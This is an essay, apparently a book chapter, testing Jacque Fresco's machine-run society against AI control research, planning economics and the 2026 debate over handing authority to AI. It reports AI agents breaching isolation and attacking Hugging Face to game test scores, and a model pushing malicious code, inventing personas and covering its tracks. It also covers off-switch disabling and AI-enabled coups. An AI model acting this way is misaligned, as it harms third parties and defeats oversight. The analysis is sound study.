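Until two incidents in July 2026, Fresco could still have said that machines acted against people only in stories and artificial tests.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, and some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem mainly to have been looking for clues to how the test was scoring them, so that they could pass it without a real solution.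 They joined the attack even though their written reasoning shows they recognised that it was outside their task. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Fresco had imagined robots that would communicate and coordinate their work when necessary, and these agents did so on a project that no human had approved.

*Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, noted that no human directed the intrusion and called it "a shift from theory to reality". As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents worked so hard to get round.

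About two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute discovered a similar problem in its own testing. The institute's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models. The target was a simulated network, but in ten of the runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, the institute stopped all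 the runs within about an hour of the first alert, and its investigation has found no resulting harm.

During the run the model described the maintainer as a made-up character in the exercise, so it may simply have been mistaken. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this by replaying the run in a simulation. They added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more of this information they added, the more likely the model was to say, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. But it still continued the attack in every observed replay with all 16 pieces. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 out of 25 replays.

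Most of the other models tested showed the same gap between their answers and their actions, although for some it depended on how the question was worded. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. Newer models do not always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model carried out such attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

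A defender of Fresco could fairly reply that people set up both tests. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt falsely suggested to the agent that it could not succeed by permitted means. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the lack of monitoring was the common failure in several such incidents, and that tests should not be run without it.

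People were careless, and monitoring might well have caught both incidents early. But in some runs AISI's agent had all the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly, and it still targeted real people. A farmer who leaves a gate open is to blame when his sheep get out, but the sheep move by themselves, and a parked tractor does not. Fresco's first claim, that all machines are like the tractor, is no longer true.

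In both incidents, the agents were after test scores. There is no sign that they sought power over people, and neither incident resembled a takeover. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the METR report's investigators, adds that the agents at OpenAI only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The AISI agents did not attack the institute's own systems or try to break out of the test environment.

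Such behaviour also seems to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million records of its models' activity, mostly from tests and training. The search found four cases in which a model had entered a real company's systems, all after someone had mistakenly connected a supposedly offline test to the internet. It may have missed other cases, because it was automated and Anthropic was examining its own product. METR's inquiry was also limited, because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Some of its figures may therefore be inaccurate, but its basic finding doesn't depend on them.

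### The off-switch game

AISI ended its incident by stopping the machines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small mathematical game to work out when a machine would have a reason to let people stop it.

A robot is considering one action, and the human it works for has an off switch. The robot moves first. It can act immediately, which includes disabling the switch, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what she values. She knows this herself, although she could not write it all down.

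Suppose the robot proposes to clear some boxes out of her attic. With probability 0.9 they contain junk, and clearing them is worth +10 to her. With probability 0.1 they contain letters from her late mother, and clearing them is worth -20. Leaving the attic alone is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7.$$

If it waits, and she never makes a mistake, she approves the clearance when the boxes hold junk and stops it when they hold the letters:

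$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9.$$

Waiting is better by 2, so a robot whose only goal is to serve her interests will leave the switch alone. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad for her. Such a human switches the robot off only when the action would be bad for her, and therefore contrary to the robot's own goal. Her decision gives the robot information about that goal, which a shutdown caused by lightning would not.

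Real people make mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer at a rate $e$, whether that means keeping the junk or throwing away the letters. Waiting is then worth

$$0.9(1-e) \times 10 - 0.1e \times 20 = 9 - 11e.$$

This is more than 7 only when $e$ is below 2/11, or about 18%. If she is wrong more often than that, the robot serves her better by disabling the switch.

The threshold also depends on how sure the robot is. Suppose it becomes convinced that the chance of letters is only 0.01. By its estimate, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$, so it will now wait only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. If it were completely certain, it would not tolerate any errors. Now suppose that she errs 5% of the time and the chance of letters is really 0.1. The robot goes ahead without her, which is worth 7, when waiting would have been worth 8.45. It was trying to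 help her, but overriding her left her worse off. In this game the danger comes from a machine that overestimates its own judgement and trusts it more than hers.

Sometimes a machine is right to rely on its own judgment over a person's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. A machine that rated people's ability to manage a complex society as low as Fresco did would treat humanity much as the car treats the toddler, and by the logic of the game it would prevent people from switching it off.

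Making machines less sure of themselves is the obvious remedy, but it can also make them less useful. A robot that is too unsure of what people want will propose the wrong things, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. The game also leaves out the value of the human's time. If answering took time worth 2 points to her, waiting for even a faultless human would be worth no more than acting at once. Someone who faced a hundred such questions a day might prefer a robot that acted without asking.

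Later work has made the human in the game more realistic. The original paper assumed that she errs less when more is at stake, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxed that assumption. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences and the robot has to estimate them. If the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants, and even that may not be enough.

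All these versions assume that the robot is trying to serve her. A robot whose goal was simply an empty attic would gain nothing by waiting, since the only thing she could do is stop it. Wiener's bottle factory is a machine of this kind. Another difficulty is that the models in the AISI replays could often give the right answer about harm when asked, but their actions did not reflect it. The game shows what a machine should do with its doubts, but designers still have to find a form of training that makes it do so.

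### When the machine knows more than its user

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) finds that without this assumption, even a helpful robot with a perfectly rational human may have a reason to act without giving her the chance to switch it off.

In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal chances, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant obtains a piece of code to do the job. The code is equally likely to be of an old type, which works only on version 1.0, or a new type, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which it has. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

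| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | -1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. The user can't see whether the code is old or new, so she decides by the average payoff. On version 1.0 the average is -1 and she refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2 and she agrees. Over the four equally likely cases, this gives an average of $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$. Now suppose the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code can at worst fail to delete the files, and the user can answer correctly because she knows that any question is about new code. The average rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$, which is the best the pair can do. Both therefore do better when the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the user never makes a mistake.

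In real life the assistant could tell her what type of code it had. Garber and colleagues showed that if it can pass on everything it has observed, it can safely leave every decision to her. But if it can send only a limited message, the best arrangement sometimes has it defer to her less than if it could send no message at all. Giving her more information can have the same perverse effect.

One of their results is that a machine that observes everything its user observes never needs to wait for her, because it would learn nothing new from her answer. In the attic, the robot waited because only she knew what the boxes meant to her. Fresco's worldwide network of sensors would bring his computers closer to observing everything people observe. The better such a system became at predicting what people want, the less reason it would have to ask them, even if it served them perfectly. The users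 in these models lose nothing by not being asked, because the models measure only outcomes. People who value being asked for its own sake will want the machine to ask even when it already knows the answer.

### Tools instead of agents

If the trouble starts when machines choose their own actions, people could build machines that only give advice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organisation that warned of disaster from advanced AI. His model was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it for the driver to follow, change or ignore. An agent would calculate the best action and carry it out, whereas a tool would do the same calculation but only show the user the action, its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky's proposal would keep AI at the extension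 end of the scale used for cranes and shopping assistants.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the organisation, replied in the same year that the difficulty would only shift to checking the machine's plans. A driver can check a route at a glance because she knows what roads are for, but she could not check a million-step plan for reorganising an economy, and the machine would have to choose what to include in a summary. If she approved a plan she couldn't understand, she would only be carrying out the machine's decisions.

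Another reply is that agents will outcompete tools in the market. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system which has to wait for a person is slower and more expensive than one that acts. An agent can also learn more, because it can choose which experiments to run and which data to collect. A firm whose traders approve each deal by hand will struggle to compete with one whose software trades in milliseconds. Events since then have largely supported this argument. Companies now sell assistants that shop, write software and answer customers, and AISI (2026) noted that people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervision. Customers will generally pay more for a completed purchase than for a list of recommendations.

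*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) revived the proposal in a more careful form. Its "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions, stating how probable each answer was. Because it would consider several theories at once, it should be less prone to the overconfidence that causes the damage in the attic. The paper also proposes using the Scientist AI to check what agents do. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a fixed rule would block the action if that probability was too high. With a limit of 5%, the rule would stop a robot with an estimated 10% chance of throwing away the letters, however confident the robot was.

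The design is still a research programme, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded a nonprofit called LawZero in 2025 to pursue it. It also has a loophole, because anyone with a machine that answers questions truthfully can ask it which action would best achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and ask again. A few lines of code could automate these steps and turn the machine into an agent, so the proposal depends on people choosing not to write that code.

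Fresco has a point that a resource-based economy would have no firms competing to replace tools with agents, but people would still want the convenience of agents. If machines were only tools, a city of a million people who each asked for five things a day would need somebody to approve five million decisions daily. At ten seconds each, this would take about 1,700 people working eight hours a day, and at that speed they would approve nearly everything. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 100,000 people, a tenth of the city, in a society that promised to abolish dull work. An agent is probably good enough for parcels, since anyone who gets the wrong one can send it back the next day. But a city decides where to put a hospital only once in a generation, so a tool could set out three sites and the likely consequences of each, and residents would need no more than a few evenings to debate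 them.

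## Who sets the goals when machines make the decisions

Fresco reserved one job for people, selecting the ends, and residents debating three sites for a hospital would be doing that job. But his chapter on decision-making leaves them little to debate. He asks, "What end do we wish the culture to serve?", and replies that once a society has made its mission the well-being of all people and the protection of the environment, "the answers become readily available". These answers include clean air and water, nutritious food, efficient transport and good health care. Hardly anybody would vote against this list, but difficulties arise when two items on it need the same piece of land.

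Fresco thought computers could take over at that point, because their sensors would supply information instead of opinion. He compared the process to the body's response to an infected toe, which needs "no committee meeting of cells". The Venus Project relies on the same idea when it answers that "no one" makes the decisions. In its account, a survey establishes what resources exist and what people need, and the decision follows from the results. But people, unlike cells, have plans of their own. Nobody thinks the white blood cells that die in huge numbers fighting an infection should have had a vote, whereas the people of a district that goes without a hospital can reasonably expect a vote on that decision.

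### One site and three districts

Suppose three districts of equal size share one vacant site, which would suit a hospital, a park or a school. Each district ranks the options:

| District | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Hospital | Park | School |
| East | Park | School | Hospital |
| South | School | Hospital | Park |

North and South prefer the hospital to the park, North and East prefer the park to the school, and East and South prefer the school to the hospital. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the city builds, two of the three districts would have preferred the same alternative.

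The city could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If the first vote is between the hospital and the park, the school wins the second. If it is between the park and the school, the hospital wins, and if it is between the school and the hospital, the park wins. The person or computer that sets the order therefore chooses what gets built.

Better sensors would not settle which goals a machine should pursue. A survey might show that a hospital on the site would save two lives a year and that a school would spare 400 children an hour's travel a day. These facts might lead a district to change how it ranks the two projects, but no instrument can measure how many hours of children's travel are worth one life. A programmer could enter a figure, or the computer could infer one from people's past behaviour, but somebody would still have to decide that it was the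 right one to use.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles in 1785. They are fairly rare. If three voters are equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three options, a circle occurs one time in 18. But ordinary disagreements still need a rule to settle them, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The districts could vote, draw lots, or give priority to the poorest. A machine can carry out any of these, but the survey doesn't determine which is fair.

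An abundant society could often build all three buildings, but only one of them can go on the site.

Robin Cox, a socialist who shares Fresco's hope for a world of free goods, makes a similar objection in *Against Technocracy (Part 2)*. He separates individual choices from joint ones. A program may help a person choose what to consume, or even anticipate the choice, but the choice is still that person's. Joint decisions affect many people, who should all have a say, and Cox argues that no machine can make these decisions because "they involve human values and human interests". This shows only that a machine would have to get the values from somewhere, and it could do that by asking people to vote. Cox quotes Fresco as calling democracy "a con game", so Fresco was unlikely to welcome that remedy.

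### Planning without prices

Even a society that agreed on its goals would have to work out how to reach them, and economists have argued for a century about whether it could do so without a market. Ludwig von Mises started the debate in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. Suppose a planner who wants to bring water to a town can use more copper and less labour, or the reverse. To know which is less wasteful, she has to know what else people could have done with the copper and the labour. Market prices express the value of both in the same unit. Mises argued that without prices, she would have only tonnes of copper and hours of labour, and no common unit for comparing them.

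The Venus Project would keep its accounts only in physical quantities. Cox regards this as an advance, because people who take goods freely don't need to check whether one thing is worth as much as another. He is right about someone who takes a coat from a shelf, but somebody still has to choose between making coats and tents when both require the same nylon.

Friedrich Hayek raised a second difficulty in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy needs is local and short-lived, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and no planner has all of it. He used tin to illustrate how a market handles this problem. If a mine closes, the price goes up, and thousands of users economise on tin without knowing why it has become scarce.

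Supporters of planning replied that computers would solve the problem. The Polish economist Oskar Lange wrote in the 1960s that one could put the equations of an economy into an electronic computer and have the answer in under a second. This was too optimistic. In an essay of 2012, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi considered a standard method of planning whose running time grows roughly with the number of variables to the power of 3.5. Suppose a computer can solve a plan with 12 million variables in one second. A plan with a thousand times as many, to allow for differences of place, time and quality, would take

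$$1000^{3.5} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{10} \text{ seconds},$$

or about a thousand years. Faster computers and approximate methods shorten this a great deal, since a plan can be useful without being perfect. Calculating power is probably no longer the main obstacle.

AI has also weakened Hayek's point about local knowledge. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can record know-how that only people on the spot used to have, and can process far more of it in one place. Both changes favour central decisions over local ones. Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell are more sceptical. *AI as Social Technology*, their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, denies that even artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

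People also need a reason to tell the planner the truth. If everything is free, the head of a clinic loses nothing by asking for three scanners when she needs one. American food banks dealt with this problem by bidding for food. Until 2005 their national network, Feeding America, shared out donated food by a formula that measured need but ignored what each food bank already had, so it might offer potatoes to Idaho, which grows more of them than any other state. The network then gave each food bank an allowance of artificial money to bid with, and gave more to those in greater need. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017), by Canice Prendergast, an economist who helped design the system, reports that food banks bid far more for a pound of cereal than for a pound of fresh vegetables, which the old formula had treated as equal. The allowances did not depend on wealth, so Fresco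 could have adopted the scheme without bringing back rich and poor, though he would have had to accept something very like prices.

Suppose, finally, that the computers are fast enough and everyone is honest. A town has 100 tonnes of steel. A clinic takes 10 tonnes and a flat takes 5, so the town could build 10 clinics, 20 flats or a mixture. If the planners count one clinic as worth three flats, the best plan is 10 clinics and no flats. If they count it as worth one and a half, the best plan is 20 flats and no clinics, even though the steel, sensors and computer are the same. A real town would want some of each, and each extra clinic would be worth less than the one before, but the plan would still depend on how much the planners valued clinics and flats. Mises and Hayek doubted that planners could find the best means to a given end. Computers may well let planners do that, but they wouldn't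 make it any easier to choose the end.

### Goals adjusted to fit the system

In Fresco's scheme, people choose the goals and the machines then pursue them. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that large technical systems often work the other way round. He used the term "reverse adaptation" for "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

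The process begins when people attach a general wish to a particular device. They want to get about, so they want cars. They then want whatever cars depend on, including roads and fuel, because they would be less mobile without it. Winner remarked that whenever he switched on his typewriter, he was in effect voting for his electricity company's entire network. People also start to apply the system's standards to the rest of their lives. Winner's example was speed reading, which treats a book as information to take in as fast as possible, although a slow reader may get more out of it by stopping to think.

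What computers can easily measure can also influence the goals people set. American pupils spent much of their last school years practising for multiple-choice entrance exams, which a computer could mark. The exams did not test writing, and by the 1970s teachers were warning the organisation that ran them that schools would stop valuing it. Something similar could happen in a city that chose "good health care" as a goal. Its computers could easily count empty beds and minutes of waiting, but it would be harder to record whether a nurse sat with a dying man. When residents reviewed the goal ten years later, they would have figures on beds and waiting times for the whole period, and would probably set the next goal in those terms.

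Some of this adjustment is harmless. Nobody wanted a record collection before recorded music existed, and wanting one did not make people worse off. The adjustment can also be reversed, at least where people outside the system have the power to object. The SAT, the main American college entrance exam, added a compulsory essay in 2005, partly because the University of California had pressed for changes, although the exam's owners later made the essay optional and then dropped it.

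Winner also distinguished using a technology from merely enjoying its products, as most consumers do. People who use a tool take part in everything from choosing a purpose to producing the result, and along the way they learn what it takes to achieve that purpose. A family that builds its own house, for example, usually changes the plans halfway through. Fresco's citizens would choose the ends and enjoy the products, but machines would do everything in between, so the citizens would miss the stage at which people most often discover that they wanted the wrong thing.

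Winner added that he was not claiming "the car literally drives itself". Some cars now drive themselves, and they have become the favourite example of people who think machines should make more of society's decisions.

### The case for handover

In a handover, people deliberately transfer authority over decisions to machines. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, reported how its supporters reason: once the statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all. In general form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

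1. In some domain, machines make better decisions than people.
2. Better decisions are what people want in that domain.
3. So authority over those decisions should pass to machines.

Driving is well suited to machine control because nearly everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better, and most passengers don't care who brakes. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had analysed more than 270 million miles of its cars' driving and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis is the company's own, but the difference is large. Some people enjoy driving and would be sorry to give it up, but that is a weak reason to put others at risk.

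Even in a driverless car, only limited authority passes to the machine. The passenger chooses the destination, and the state decides whether the car is allowed on the road. In October 2023, after a driverless car run by the company Cruise hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the street, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits.

In medicine, the argument works for some decisions and fails for others. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 by the usual method, and had 44% less reading to do. The women presumably all wanted their cancers found, so it makes sense to let the software decide which scans need a second radiologist.

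Choosing a treatment is different because the best choice depends on what the patient values. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,643 British men with early prostate cancer. About 3% died of it, with no significant difference between treatments. The cancer spread in 9.4% of the men whom doctors only monitored and in 4.7% of those who had surgery, but surgery left more men incontinent or impotent. A machine could predict each man's risks better than his doctor, but two men with identical risks could still choose differently and both be right. The second premise is true for them only if "better" means better by each man's own standards, so the machine has to get those standards from the men themselves.

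Legislation is the hardest case, because legislators usually disagree about what counts as better. Machines can already help draft laws. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written, which stopped the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed this only after the vote. The text was evidently good enough, but it became law because elected councillors voted for it, and even a better ordinance would have had no authority without their vote. Voters who lose an argument generally obey the result because they had a fair chance to win and will get another, and a machine's greater accuracy does not give them that chance.

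The argument is therefore sound where people agree on what a good result is, care only about the result, and can check it and take the authority back. Many decisions meet these conditions, including most of those involved in running a warehouse or a power grid. A supporter of handover could reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be better than people at judging values, and would know what they would want if they thought about it for long enough. Such a machine would have less reason to consult anyone, as in the off-switch game, and people might not be free under it even if it ruled well. But it would first have to show people that its judgement of values was better than theirs, and they would have only their own values to judge it by.

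### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about handing control to AI in November 2026. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the subject in a lecture at Harvard the month before. He published an adapted version, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on OpenAI's website on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his audience that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls companies and governments. He said that people in the industry agreed this was inevitable but not that it was good, and that he despised the idea.

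Ball also gave a reason to doubt it. Believers in the consensus who had heard today's AI described five or ten years ago would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. This is fair evidence that displacement has been slower than they expected, although people can keep their jobs and still lose their say in what an institution does. Ball admitted that he might be wrong. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that many of liberalism's foundations might "have to go out the window" if companies run entirely by AI began to beat those run by people.

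Ruxandra Teslo described similar attitudes in *Handing over humanity* (2026), published a week before Ball's essay. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found that many people there saw rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One man who was building AI told her that he didn't prefer it but could see no other destination. She also quoted the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had first satisfied themselves that its values were right. Teslo asked what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would consent to it. Her evidence is anecdotal. Alexander's condition is demanding, but it doesn't answer her question about consent, because the people who satisfied themselves might be a few hundred engineers.

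On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reported.

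Three days later Mills wrote that these remarks were aimed at Anthropic. Unnamed sources told her that some of the company's employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, its chief executive. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would lead research and give orders to humans. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

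Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. In Newsweek, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he compared the question to the old argument about autocracy, and said that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, this would not justify giving up self-determination. He opposed letting AI govern society, but distinguished this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. His view on tasks was mixed. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) noted that he would accept limits on using AI to build its successors, and a slower pace where people need time to adapt to losing their jobs. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI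 should be just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans.

Outside observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it consistent with everything else Amodei had said in public and called the original report's framing uncharitable. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thought it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The two Axios articles do not really contradict each other, because employees can hold a view that their chief executive rejects. The companies involved all compete for customers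 and public approval, which is a reason to give their products more weight than their statements. The Straits Times pointed out that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September.

A program can perform a task and govern people at the same time, so Amodei's distinction is sound only in clear cases, such as a car that drives someone to work. An AI that writes all the software for assessing benefit claims will settle dozens of details that the law left open, such as what happens when a form arrives a day late. Settling each detail is part of a task, but together the details determine who gets paid. In Fresco's cities, one connected system would do nearly all the tasks, so by the time the last of them was automated, the system would be governing the city without anyone having voted for it to do so. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears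 something similar. He thinks that within 5 to 20 years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science, and people who don't understand a system can't usefully set its goals.

Mowshowitz doubts that anybody has a plan to avoid handing control to AI. He says the companies know that people don't want a handover, but every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or unstable. He may be too pessimistic about less powerful systems, which people can still check and replace.

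On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Oversight would help people stop a machine that is doing something wrong, but it would not by itself settle who decides what counts as wrong. Countries that agree on human control may still disagree about that.

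### Albania's artificial minister

Albania's government has already given a machine, Diella, the title of minister. Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on the country's online portal for public services, where it helped people obtain official documents. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that it would join his cabinet and take charge of public tenders, the contracts that the state awards to private firms. He promised that the tenders would become completely free of corruption. Diella appeared on a screen in parliament as a woman in traditional dress, while opposition members protested.

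Procurement is a reasonable place to try handing decisions to machines, because Albania has a long history of rigged tenders and software has no family ties to bidders. A computer can check which bids meets the stated conditions and which is cheapest. But an official who wants a particular firm to win can write the conditions to suit it, and software that can't be bribed would then pick that firm every time. Somebody also has to decide whether the country needs a new road.

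In practice Diella seems to have decided very little. By the government's count, it had helped to issue about 36,600 documents before its promotion. Rama said that Diella would take over tenders step by step, and by the end of 2025 there was no public evidence that it had awarded any contracts. The decree that created the post made Rama responsible for it, so the decisions were still legally his. The state's information technology agency developed Diella with help from Microsoft. In December 2025 the agency's director and her deputy were under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders.

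## Who holds power over the automated system

Albania's prosecutors were investigating the people behind the artificial minister, and 75 years earlier Norbert Wiener had told his readers to look at the people behind such machines. In December 1948 Father Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed Wiener's book *Cybernetics* in Le Monde under the headline "Towards the governing machine". *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010) treats the review as an early dystopia of the computer age. Dubarle imagined a machine that would gather information about a whole population, treat politics as a game and work out the best moves. The state would then be the best-informed player in every contest, and he thought Hobbes's all-powerful Leviathan would look like a pleasant joke beside it.

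In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener quoted the review at length but disagreed about the danger. He thought such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, and saw a more immediate danger that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to control everyone else. He also feared that leaders might govern by methods so narrow and indifferent to people that they could have come from a machine.

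The first part of this reply is out of date, since AI agents have now attacked real targets that nobody told them to attack. The second part would hold no matter how good the machines became. A perfectly obedient machine does whatever its controller wants, so solving the problem of takeover would make Wiener's problem worse. People give three answers to who that controller would be: the owners or officials who command the system, the engineers who build it, or no one.

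### Owners and officials

In *Four Futures* (2011), the American socialist writer Peter Frase supposed that machines had taken over all necessary labour. He sorted the possible societies by whether resources would be abundant or scarce and whether people would live as equals or under an elite.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Communism: people take what they want | Rentism: people pay owners for permission to make things |
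| Scarcity | Socialism: people ration resources by a democratic plan | Exterminism: the rich no longer need the poor, and fear them |

Fresco's plan is a version of what Frase calls communism. Rentism has the same machines. Frase explains it with the replicator from *Star Trek*, a device that makes any object at the press of a button. Suppose one company owns the design of the replicator and only licenses it, and other companies own the patterns for particular objects. A man who wants a cup of Earl Grey tea must pay for the pattern every time, although the tea costs almost nothing to make. If he used his replicator to make a second replicator for his neighbour, he would break the law. Carson (2016) argues in *Techno-Utopianism, Counterfeit and Real* that knowledge yields an income only if its owner can restrict access to it. Some farmers already face a mild form of this restriction, because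 software locks have stopped many owners of John Deere tractors from doing their own repairs. The US Federal Trade Commission sued the company over the repair restrictions in January 2025.

Frase argues that people might still charge for tea in a world of plenty, because money also gives them status and power over others. Nobody can spend a billion dollars on himself, he notes, yet some hedge fund managers make that much in a year and still want more. They might want to keep their status and power even when they no longer needed money for goods. This is a serious objection to the Venus Project's hope that free goods would remove the motive for abusing power.

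People without wages can't pay licence fees, which is a weakness of rentism. The owners as a group would gain if the state taxed them and gave the money to their customers, but each owner would rather have the others pay the tax. Frase also thought the arrangement could last only while most people accepted it as legitimate. While it lasted, it would need lawyers and many guards. He noted in passing that drones could replace the guards, and a regime guarded by machines can survive with much less acceptance.

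### Rule with few helpers

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within three hours, lawmakers had got into the building and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited that vote partly to the soldiers and police, who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines would have carried out the same orders without that reluctance.

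*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even a dictator needs personnel to use force and civil servants to run the government, and examines how AI could remove this check. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and describes three ways such AI could help a small group seize power.

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him, so nobody is left to refuse an order or warn a journalist.
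- **Secret loyalty.** Someone trains a system to serve him in a way that tests don't reveal, and the army and the ministries then adopt it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government use the most capable system before anyone else has one like it.

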